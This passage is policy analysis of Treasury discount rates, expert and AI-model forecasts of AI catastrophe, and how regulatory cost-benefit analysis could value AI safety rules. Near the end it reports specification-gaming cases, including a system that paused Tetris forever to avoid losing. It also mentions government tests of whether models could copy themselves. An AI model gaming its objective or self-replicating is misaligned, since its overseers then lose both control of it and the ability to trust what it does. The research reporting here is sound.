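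By 2026 the Treasury defined L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that officials do not normally include in an appraisal. L also included a small premium for "systemic" risk, because most projects bring the most benefit when the country is already doing well.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that L mixed existential risk, individuals' risk of dying and the risk of obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". About 1 percent of the British population dies each year, so individual mortality alone could account for all of L. But a flood barrier still benefits everyone else after one person dies. Freeman and Groom conclude in their technical annexes that the value of L overstates the risk of complete societal collapse.

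The Treasury's long-term rates are also incompatible with a fixed 1 percent chance of losing everything. In the version without impatience, the rate falls to 0.86 percent after 300 years. With L constant at 1 percent, the rate could fall that low only if the Treasury expected people to become poorer.

The Treasury applies lower discount rates to later years because it is uncertain about the future values of the rates' components. Disagreement about L alone would have this effect. Suppose half of a group of experts put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the other half at 1.9 percent, an average of 1 percent. The chance of getting through a century is 90 percent on the first view and 15 percent on the second, which averages to 53 percent. A known yearly risk of 1 percent would give only 37 percent. An official who projects the experts' average yearly figure over a century will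 therefore overstate the chance of catastrophe.

Little published evidence supports the choice of 1 percent. HM Treasury cites studies and gives a range of plausible values for impatience, growth and μ. Several of these values come from a review of the discount rate that Freeman, Groom and Michael Spackman completed for it in 2018. It cites no study and gives no range for L, only the assumed value and one example, natural disasters. It acknowledges that the probability of catastrophe differs between countries, and tells officials who appraise overseas aid that another rate may be appropriate.

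### No credit for reducing the risk

A higher L makes every distant benefit worth less. The table shows the present value of a £100 million benefit that arrives in 50 years, using the February 2026 rates and changing only L:

| L | Present value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | £31 million |
| 1 percent | £20 million |
| 2 percent | £12 million |

The catastrophe allowance makes sense for a bridge, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to use it, but it makes much less sense for a policy that would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

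If the yearly chance of a catastrophe really is 1 percent and a policy would halve it, the chance of getting through 30 years without one rises from 74 to 86 percent. Every benefit expected in year 30 therefore becomes more likely to arrive. If L fell to 0.5 percent to reflect this, the discount rate would fall to 3 percent, and a £100 million benefit in year 30 would be worth £41 million today instead of £36 million. For a society with benefits of £1 trillion a year, the gain over 30 years would be about £1.2 trillion.

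In practice, the Treasury sets L in advance, and officials use the same rate with and without the policy. They value the benefit in year 30 at £36 million either way, so the policy gains nothing through the discount rate, however much it reduces the risk.

An official can still count the reduction directly as a benefit, but this requires a probability for the particular disaster, which L does not provide. The official must also avoid counting the same danger twice. For example, they would do so if they multiplied the benefit in year 30 by the 74 percent chance of reaching that year and then discounted it at a rate that already includes L, which would reduce its value to £26 million. In principle they should remove from L any risk they count directly, but nobody knows how much of the 1 percent each risk represents.

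### A new meaning for L

Freeman and Groom submitted their review on June 30, 2026. They recommended keeping L at 1 percent but with "a very different conceptual justification". L would become a risk premium, reflecting how closely a project's benefits rise and fall with society's wealth, instead of an allowance for catastrophe.

To see how such a premium works, suppose that consumption is equally likely to be 10 percent above or 10 percent below normal. One project pays £12 in the good case and £8 in the bad one, and a second pays the reverse, so both have an expected value of £10. With μ at 1.25, as the review recommends, a pound is worth about £0.89 in the good case and £1.14 in the bad one. The first project is then worth £9.89 and the second £10.40. An ordinary project resembles the first, so it should have a higher discount rate than a safe one.

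Some economists had argued that governments could ignore this effect because they spread risk over so many projects and taxpayers. Freeman and Groom thought that recent evidence made this position hard to support. Their estimates of the premium varied widely:

| Source of the estimate | Premium |
|---|---|
| Standard economic model of risk and consumption | Very low |
| The same model with rare disasters added | 0.3 to 0.5 percent |
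| All sources of risk in the Treasury's welfare framework | 0.5 percent |
| Survey of economists and other interested people | About 1 percent |
| Comparable guidance in other countries | Mostly 0 to 2 percent |
| Returns in financial markets | 1.9 percent |

They chose 1 percent after weighing all of these, so L is still a judgment, but one that others can now check against evidence.

Rare disasters also enter the review's calculation in another place. If there is a small chance that people will be much poorer in future, safe benefits that reach them then are worth more today. Freeman and Groom therefore added a new term, R, which lowers the rate by half a percentage point:

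δ + (μ × g) + R = 0.5 + (1.25 × 1.5) − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

They compared this with other evidence, including the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, and rounded it up to 2 percent. They then added the 1 percent premium to reach a standard rate of 3 percent.

R and the old L have opposite signs because they describe different kinds of disaster. The chance of extinction raises the discount rate, because nobody would be alive to receive later benefits. The chance of a disaster that leaves survivors poor lowers the rate, because benefits that reach them are worth more than usual. A single catastrophe allowance cannot represent both effects. The review's formula has a term for disasters that people survive but no separate term for extinction.

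Economic history is little help in estimating the risk of extinction. Freeman and Groom used records of British consumption from 1830 to 2025 to decide how their discount rates should decline over time. Such a record can include wars and depressions but not extinction, because only a society that survived could have produced it.

The review's summary of findings does not mention AI, and it refers to existential risk only as one component of the old L. It does cover two kinds of proposal that the standard rate does not suit: those with effects more than 125 years away, and "transformational" projects, which may change the economy's growth rate. For both, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials analyse the effects on social welfare directly instead of relying on a fixed rate.

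They also recommended ending sensitivity tests of the discount rate, so that each combination of risk and time period has only one rate. An official who disagreed with the Treasury about the likelihood of catastrophe would then have to change the estimated benefits instead of the rate.

### A lower rate for "social insurance"

The review's proposal for "social insurance" projects, such as preparations for pandemics and measures against the largest terrorist attacks, comes closest to rewarding the prevention of catastrophes. Freeman and Groom recommended a premium of minus 0.5 percent for these projects instead of plus 1 percent, which gives a rate of 1.5 percent for the first 30 years. A department could use this rate only in exceptional cases and with the Treasury's consent.

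The value of the lower rate depends on when the disaster is likely to come. The table shows the present value of an expected benefit of £100 million:

| Benefit arrives in | At 3 percent | At 1.5 percent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £97.1 million | £98.5 million | 1.5 percent |
| 10 years | £74.4 million | £86.2 million | 16 percent |
| 30 years | £41.2 million | £64.0 million | 55 percent |

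This allowance is very small for a danger in the near future. Under the formula in the withdrawn 2023 version of Circular A-4, a person would pay about four times the expected loss to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing nine-tenths of their income. The lower British rate would add only 1.5 percent to the value of preventing such a loss next year. A discount rate is a poor way to account for people's aversion to ruin, because its effect builds up over time and that aversion does not depend on the date.

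The lower rate also applies to an expected benefit, so the department still needs a probability for the disaster.

### The rate since October 2026

Parashuraman reported for Reuters on September 4 that the Treasury would cut the rate to 3 percent. John Healey, the chancellor, confirmed the change in the Budget on October 28, and HM Treasury updated the Green Book the same day. Its formal response to the review appears in *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (HM Treasury 2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They also agreed to review the rate every five years.

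The new headline rate of 3 percent equals the review's 2 percent for safe benefits plus 1 percent for risk. Other combinations also add up to 3 percent, so the match alone does not show that the Treasury has adopted the new meaning of L or the lower rate for social insurance.

The cut will matter most for long-lived projects such as railways and hospitals. Over the ten years that departments normally use for a regulation, it raises the value of a steady yearly benefit by less than 3 percent. The benefits of strengthening the dam would rise from about $416 million to $427 million over that period, still less than the $600 million cost.

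## Estimates of AI catastrophe and how they were produced, 2022 to 2026

By late 2026, published probabilities of an AI catastrophe ranged from well under 1 percent to 70 percent, and the highest came from individuals. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10 percent that AI would kill everyone within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

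Nobody elicited these numbers under a protocol. Surveys and forecasting studies are more structured, but they differ in the event being estimated, the deadline and the respondents, so their results are hard to compare.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, runs a monthly survey of the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people who have predicted short-run events unusually well.

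Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this as a disaster in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, or more than 800 million people out of a world population of about 8 billion. FRI also asked how the answer would change if AI remained only a capable assistant to human workers ("slow progress"), or if by 2030 it matched or surpassed the best people at mental and physical tasks ("rapid progress").

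The last row of the table comes from a separate FRI project, in which AI models answered a similar question in September:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
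| Four AI models | 0.47 percent | 6 percent | 12.3 percent |

Assuming the same risk every year, the figures in the first row imply a yearly probability of about 0.07 or 0.08 percent, whichever date one uses. The panel's medians therefore don't suggest that the danger is concentrated in the next few years.

In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first. They also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right.

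### Forecasts by AI models

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which produced the estimate in the last row of the table. Four leading AI models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short rationale. FRI repeats this weekly and publishes the median. For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra).

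FRI argues that the models' estimates deserve trust because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. That test covers questions that can be answered soon. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but writes that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. The models may also find human estimates of AI risk when they search the web. If so, their agreement with experts is weak confirmation.

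*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a single question from an earlier survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a 90 percent interval, a brief explanation and the most likely cause. The answers provide less evidence than 241 independent estimates would, because developers train the models on much of the same text.

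### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities from a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and had to have at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The researchers found them through a database, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form.

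Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the risks they knew about. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for a world with no new AI-specific precautions and again for one with "pragmatic" precautions. They could also give written reasons. The average probabilities of catastrophic harm within five years included:

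| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 percent | 12 percent |
| Concentration of power | 18 percent | 11 percent |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17 percent | 9 percent |
| Competition between developers | 16.6 percent | 7 percent |

The first figure is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3 percent for 2030. Most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions, because a $100 billion loss is far more likely than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few high answers can raise, while FRI reports medians.

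The definition cannot explain the whole difference between the estimates. FRI also asked its panel about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62 percent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25 percent chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 percent by 2031. That is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though a threshold of 50 deaths is much easier to meet than one of a million. However, the Delphi study also counted harms not measured in deaths or money, such as the loss of democracy.

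Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own field. The researchers did not test the panel's calibration. The 24 probabilities cannot be added together, because one disaster could fall into several categories.

### The researcher survey of 2023

The most widely quoted figure, a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, is older. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent of those they contacted replied, which gave them 2,778 respondents. Different groups saw different versions of the question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

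| Cause and deadline in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5 percent | 16.2 percent |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5 percent | 14.4 percent |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 10 percent | 19.4 percent |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third version should not have a higher probability than the first. Yet its median is twice as high. Either mentioning a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine, or the groups happened to differ.

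The question would also fail EPA's clairvoyance test, because someone who knew the whole future would still have to ask how much power people must lose to count as severely disempowered.

The gap between the mean and the median matters for cost-benefit analysis because an agency that gives every respondent equal weight would base the expected value on the mean, which for the first version is more than three times the median. A minority of researchers who gave high estimates therefore accounts for much of the result.

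Estimates can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. In 2026, researchers asked the audience of a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction a similar question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper attributes the difference from the 2023 survey partly to the kind of people who chose to attend.

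### The 2022 tournament

FRI's first large study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tested whether debate would bring people's views closer together. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. FRI rewarded participants for persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the questions with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read other teams' arguments.

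Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for long-run questions FRI rewarded participants for predicting what others would answer. This encourages participants to think about opposing views, but it does not directly reward being right about the outcome.

After four months, the groups' estimates still differed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 percent and 2.1 percent, respectively.

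Recruitment may explain part of the difference. About 42 percent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Such estimates can depend heavily on how the question is phrased. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 percent under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another. People who rarely think about tiny probabilities may choose 1 or 5 percent because it sounds small.

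The Forecasting Research Institute then held a smaller and more intensive debate among 22 people who disagreed strongly, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither side moved much towards the other. More discussion is therefore unlikely to give a regulator an agreed number.

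### Which forecasters have been right so far

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that the experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

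Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new measurement put an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

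This record weakens the case for the low estimates, because LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 would be about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. It does not show that the high estimates are correct, because a forecaster who correctly predicts how fast AI improves may still be wrong about whether it kills people.

The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. FRI found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. An agency therefore could not use these accuracy scores to choose between the camps, as Cooke's method of weighting experts would require.

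Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that always predicts no change. That rule scores well when most questions are about unlikely events that don't happen. It would assign zero probability to an unprecedented catastrophe and still have an excellent score until the catastrophe occurred. Good scores on ordinary questions are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster, human or AI, can estimate the probability of rare disasters.

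### Estimates built from parts

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) applies the nuclear industry's step-by-step method to AI. Assessors search systematically for hazards, then trace the steps that could connect each one to harm. They can work forwards, for example from a model's skill at finding software flaws to the failure of a power grid, or backwards from that failure to its possible causes. They follow a workbook to make the estimates and record their reasoning. The result depends on their judgments about each step, but a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole estimate.

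Researchers have taken this approach furthest for cyberattacks, where there are records of past losses. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) addresses one part of the problem, which is how to turn an AI model's test score into a probability of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) then builds complete models of nine kinds of attack. The method has five main steps:

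1. Choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Estimate the yearly harm without AI. The researchers divide the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and gather data on the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.
3. Choose tests that indicate how much an AI model could help. The researchers use Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking and security tasks.
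4. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each quantity. A human panel does this in a Delphi exercise, and language models acting as simulated experts extend the work to more estimates.
5. Link the quantities in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how each one depends on others, and draw thousands of values from it.

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, that 2 percent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is:

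50 × 20 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million a year

Now suppose the experts think that a more capable AI model would raise the number of groups to 60, the attempts to 30, the success rate to 3 percent and the damage to $550,000:

60 × 30 × 0.03 × $550,000 = $29.7 million a year

The expected loss almost triples, although no single quantity rises by more than half. In the full method each input is a distribution, so the output is too. The published results include the proportional increase in expected harm for each kind of attack and the stages at which AI helps attackers most. Overall, in the models, AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets.

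Some of these numbers can be checked against events. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The test scores are weaker evidence, because a model may solve a self-contained exercise but fail against a company whose staff are defending it, and a test can measure little further progress once models can solve nearly all of it.

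A model of a human-level disaster has no such baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the cyberattack study, presents the general method. An analyst could in principle apply it to an AI system that escapes human control, but the second step would have no past cases to count, so the experts would have to estimate the baseline as well as the effect of AI.

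### The effect of a policy

A rule's benefit depends on how much it lowers the probability of harm, and most of these studies did not ask about that:

| Study | Event and deadline | Evidence of accuracy | Question about policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment; usually no deadline | None for this question | No |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction, or a tenth of humanity dead; by 2100 | 38 short-run questions | Not for the main estimates |
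| Delphi study, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar; five years | None | Unspecified "pragmatic" precautions |
| LEAP, 2026 | A tenth of humanity dead; by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Some short-run questions | No, only the speed of AI progress |
| AIRO, 2026 | A tenth of humanity dead; six months to 2100 | ForecastBench | Preliminary forecasts |

Experts in the Delphi study estimated that precautions would reduce the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. The researchers kept their description of the precautions short to avoid influencing the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The estimated reduction therefore can't be attributed to a particular rule.

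*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study of biological weapons, came much closer. In it, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, the experts' estimate fell to about 0.4 percent.

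A reduction of 1.1 percentage points would prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year, which is the kind of figure an impact analysis needs. But the figure rests on the experts' judgment, and they had underestimated how quickly AI would improve. A model matched the virologists in 2025, years before most of the experts expected.

Even a well-defined question about policy can mislead if it asks only how likely a disaster is with and without a rule. Suppose that AI is equally likely to prove dangerous, with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, or safe, with none. A rule would cut the 4 percent to 3 percent. Governments see warning signs, so they adopt the rule in 80 percent of the dangerous cases but only 20 percent of the safe ones. The chance of catastrophe is then:

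With the rule: 0.8 × 3 percent = 2.4 percent

Without the rule: 0.2 × 4 percent = 0.8 percent

A perfect forecaster would say that a catastrophe is three times as likely where the rule exists, even though the rule reduces the danger by a quarter. The same problem affects LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, because a world in which AI advances slowly may differ in other ways from one in which it advances fast. The difference between the forecasts for the two scenarios is therefore not an estimate of the effect of a law to slow AI down. To estimate that effect, an agency would have to ask experts to imagine the same world with and without the law.

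## Whether the guidance can accommodate estimates of AI catastrophe

An official needs a probability of AI catastrophe only if the government must analyse an AI measure. That requirement depends mostly on the measure's legal form, not on how great a danger it addresses.

### Which AI measures need an analysis

If Congress passed a law requiring AI companies to test their models, nobody would have to write a regulatory impact analysis of it, because Clinton's 1993 order does not cover acts of Congress. An agency that later issued regulations under the act would have to write one. In July 2024 the British government announced that it would seek legislation on developers of the most powerful AI models. A bill would normally need an impact assessment, although the announcement did not.

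In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for AI companies (Federal Register, 2024). It would have required them to report quarterly on plans to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster, and to answer questions about their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or could copy itself. The department classed the proposal as significant. It expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies at first and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. It described the benefits mainly as information that the government needed for national defence, but put no dollar value on them and gave no probability of catastrophe. The proposal rested on an order by President Biden. In a December 2025 order, also published in the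 Federal Register, President Trump wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's AI policy.

Export controls on commercial chips also fall under Clinton's order, because its foreign-affairs exemption does not cover trade in non-defence goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs these controls, issued its "diffusion rule" in January 2025. The rule restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some closed AI models. The official record marks it as significant, but the docket lists no supporting documents. Agencies often put a separate impact analysis among such documents. In May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

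President Trump's order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to the most capable models. It disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Neither a presidential order nor a voluntary framework is an agency rule, so neither needs an impact analysis. An instruction to a single company doesn't need one either, because Clinton's order defines a rule as a statement of general applicability. A government that relies on requests and individual instructions can therefore restrict AI without estimating costs and benefits.

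### A break-even threshold

Suppose that an agency did propose an ordinary rule, such as compulsory safety testing, at a cost of $5 billion a year, and that its only benefit was a lower chance of human extinction. Break-even analysis is the easiest method to apply because the agency can begin without a probability. With 340 million Americans and a value of $13 million per statistical life, the calculation is:

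340 million × $13 million = $4.42 quadrillion

$5 billion ÷ $4.42 quadrillion ≈ 1.1 in a million

The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of extinction by about 1.1 in a million, or one in 880,000. Each American would in effect pay about $15 a year to reduce their risk of dying by that amount.

This way of valuing a whole population is disputed. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay people want for a dangerous job, when almost everyone else survives. The implied total of $4.42 quadrillion is about 150 times what Americans produce in a year, so no society could pay it. The rule itself, however, would cost only $15 a person. The calculation also leaves out deaths abroad and people not yet born, and counting them would lower the threshold.

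The table spreads some of the published estimates evenly over the years they cover and compares them with the threshold:

| Estimate | Event | Yearly probability | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years (5 percent) | 510 in a million | 0.2 percent |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 (3 percent) | 390 in a million | 0.3 percent |
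| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 (0.38 percent) | 49 in a million | 2.3 percent |
| Sceptics in the later debate | Existential catastrophe by 2100 (0.12 percent) | 16 in a million | 7 percent |

The events in the first and last rows are broader than extinction, so the true shares there are somewhat higher. The 2026 expert panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If that catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, the rule would have to lower its yearly probability by 11 in a million, about 1.4 percent of the panel's estimate.

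All of these estimates are well above the threshold. To reject the rule because the danger is too small, an official would have to put the chance of extinction by 2100 below about 0.01 percent.

Even an inexpensive rule could reach the US thresholds for fuller analysis, because lowering the yearly probability of extinction by one in 44 million is worth $100 million, and lowering it by one in 4.4 million is worth $1 billion. The Commerce Department's $1 million reporting rule might have reached both thresholds or neither.

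### The effect of the rule

The shares in the table look small, but none of those surveys shows whether a testing rule would achieve them. A rule's benefit is the change in risk it causes, and the total risk only sets an upper limit on that change.

An official who thinks the risk from AI is higher could still be less likely to approve the rule, because its benefit also depends on how much of the risk the tests would remove. One official might accept the experts' 390 in a million but expect the tests to remove only 0.1 percent of the risk. The benefit would be $1.7 billion a year, and the rule would fail. A colleague might accept the superforecasters' 49 in a million but expect the tests to remove 5 percent of it. The benefit would then be $10.8 billion a year, and the rule would pass.

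A rule could also increase the risk, for example by moving AI development to countries with weaker precautions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase it.

A reader of their essay pointed out that it is hard to say what the risk would be without any precautions, because companies try to make AI systems controllable anyway to satisfy customers who want products that do what they ask. Regulatory analysis avoids part of this problem because its baseline is the world without the proposed rule, which includes any precautions companies would take on their own. The agency still has to predict those precautions, because if most companies would run the tests voluntarily, requiring them adds little safety.

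### Using a probability distribution

At $5 billion a year, the testing rule is well above the level at which the 2003 Circular A-4 requires a formal probability analysis. The agency could ask experts about both the yearly risk and the share of it that the rule would remove, then draw from the two distributions in a Monte Carlo model. In a simplified version, each quantity has two possible values, and all four combinations are equally likely:

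| Yearly risk | Share removed | Yearly benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 in a million | 2 percent | $34.5 billion | +$29.5 billion |
| 390 in a million | 0.1 percent | $1.7 billion | –$3.3 billion |
| 49 in a million | 2 percent | $4.3 billion | –$0.7 billion |
| 49 in a million | 0.1 percent | $0.2 billion | –$4.8 billion |

The average net benefit is $5.2 billion a year, so the rule passes, although it fails in three of the four cases. If the first case had a probability of 10 percent and the others shared the rest equally, the rule would still narrowly pass, but at 5 percent it would fail. The decision therefore depends on how likely the experts think it is that the danger is large and testing works.

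The circular permits this analysis, but its exception for cases without a scientifically defensible distribution would also let the agency avoid it.

An agency that went ahead would have to commission new estimates of the rule's effect, and it would need OMB approval to ask more than nine people.

### Scenarios and descriptions in words

If the agency cannot defend any weights, it may publish the four cases without an average. Under the guidance that Farber proposed on Legal Planet, it would also need credible scientific evidence that the worst case could happen.

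Some evidence of this kind exists for AI. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes early cases in which systems did something their designers didn't intend. One system paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Researchers trained another to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, and when they moved the coin, the system kept going right. These cases show that training can produce the wrong goal, but not that a system with the wrong goal could kill everyone. An agency could therefore support the first step of such a scenario much better than the last.

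Trump's 2025 order on science would probably not rule out the worst case, because of its exception for pertinent scenarios, although OIRA could disagree.

The agency could also describe the danger only in words, as the Commerce Department did in 2024. This is the least demanding option, but the total would then show a loss of $5 billion a year. Circular A-4 would also call for a break-even analysis, because the benefit missing from the total is the whole reason for the rule.

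### Switching values in Britain

A British department would report the threshold as a switching value. The Home Office valued each prevented death at £3.0 million in its assessment of the premises-security law. At that value, for a population of 69 million, a measure that costs £100 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of extinction by about 0.5 in a million. Because the British value is lower than the American one, a British measure must remove about three times as much risk to justify the same cost per person.

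Companies in the US and China develop most of the leading AI models, so a British law alone would probably remove only a small share of the danger. The UK government also defines social value as value to UK residents, which leaves out most of the people such a law might save.

Departments must set measurable objectives for a proposal and explain how it would achieve them. Nobody can measure whether a law has prevented extinction, so a department would need a more immediate objective, such as testing every new model above a certain size. The law could then meet its objective without any evidence that it had made a catastrophe less likely. The department could use a subjective probability to link testing to the risk of catastrophe, but the Green Book does not require one.

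### Information quality and peer review

A US agency that relied on a survey to justify the testing rule would have to treat the survey as influential information, because the rule has no other benefit. It could meet many of OMB's 2002 requirements by publishing the questions, answers and calculations, but it would also need a central estimate and bounds. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The rule would have to remove 3.5 percent of the risk at the lower bound and 0.07 percent at the upper bound. The agency would have to explain why it preferred these answers to the superforecasters', three-quarters of which were 1 percent or lower.

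With effects above $500 million a year, the assessment would need the stricter form of peer review, and independent reviewers would be hard to find. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI are employed by the companies the rule would regulate, or own shares in them. The panel would lose some expertise without these people, but its independence would be open to challenge if they took part.

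A survey of AI risk could pass the 2002 tests and still fail today, given the 2025 guidance on science and given that officials refuse to put a dollar value even on carbon dioxide and fine particles. The break-even threshold is less likely to fail because it uses only the rule's cost, the population and a standard value of life, but an official would still have to defend the judgment that the rule meets it.

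### The case that ordinary analysis justifies large spending

Some advocates of preventing catastrophes appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley consider this argument unsuitable for democratic governments, because it could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more prevention even if it gives no weight to future generations.

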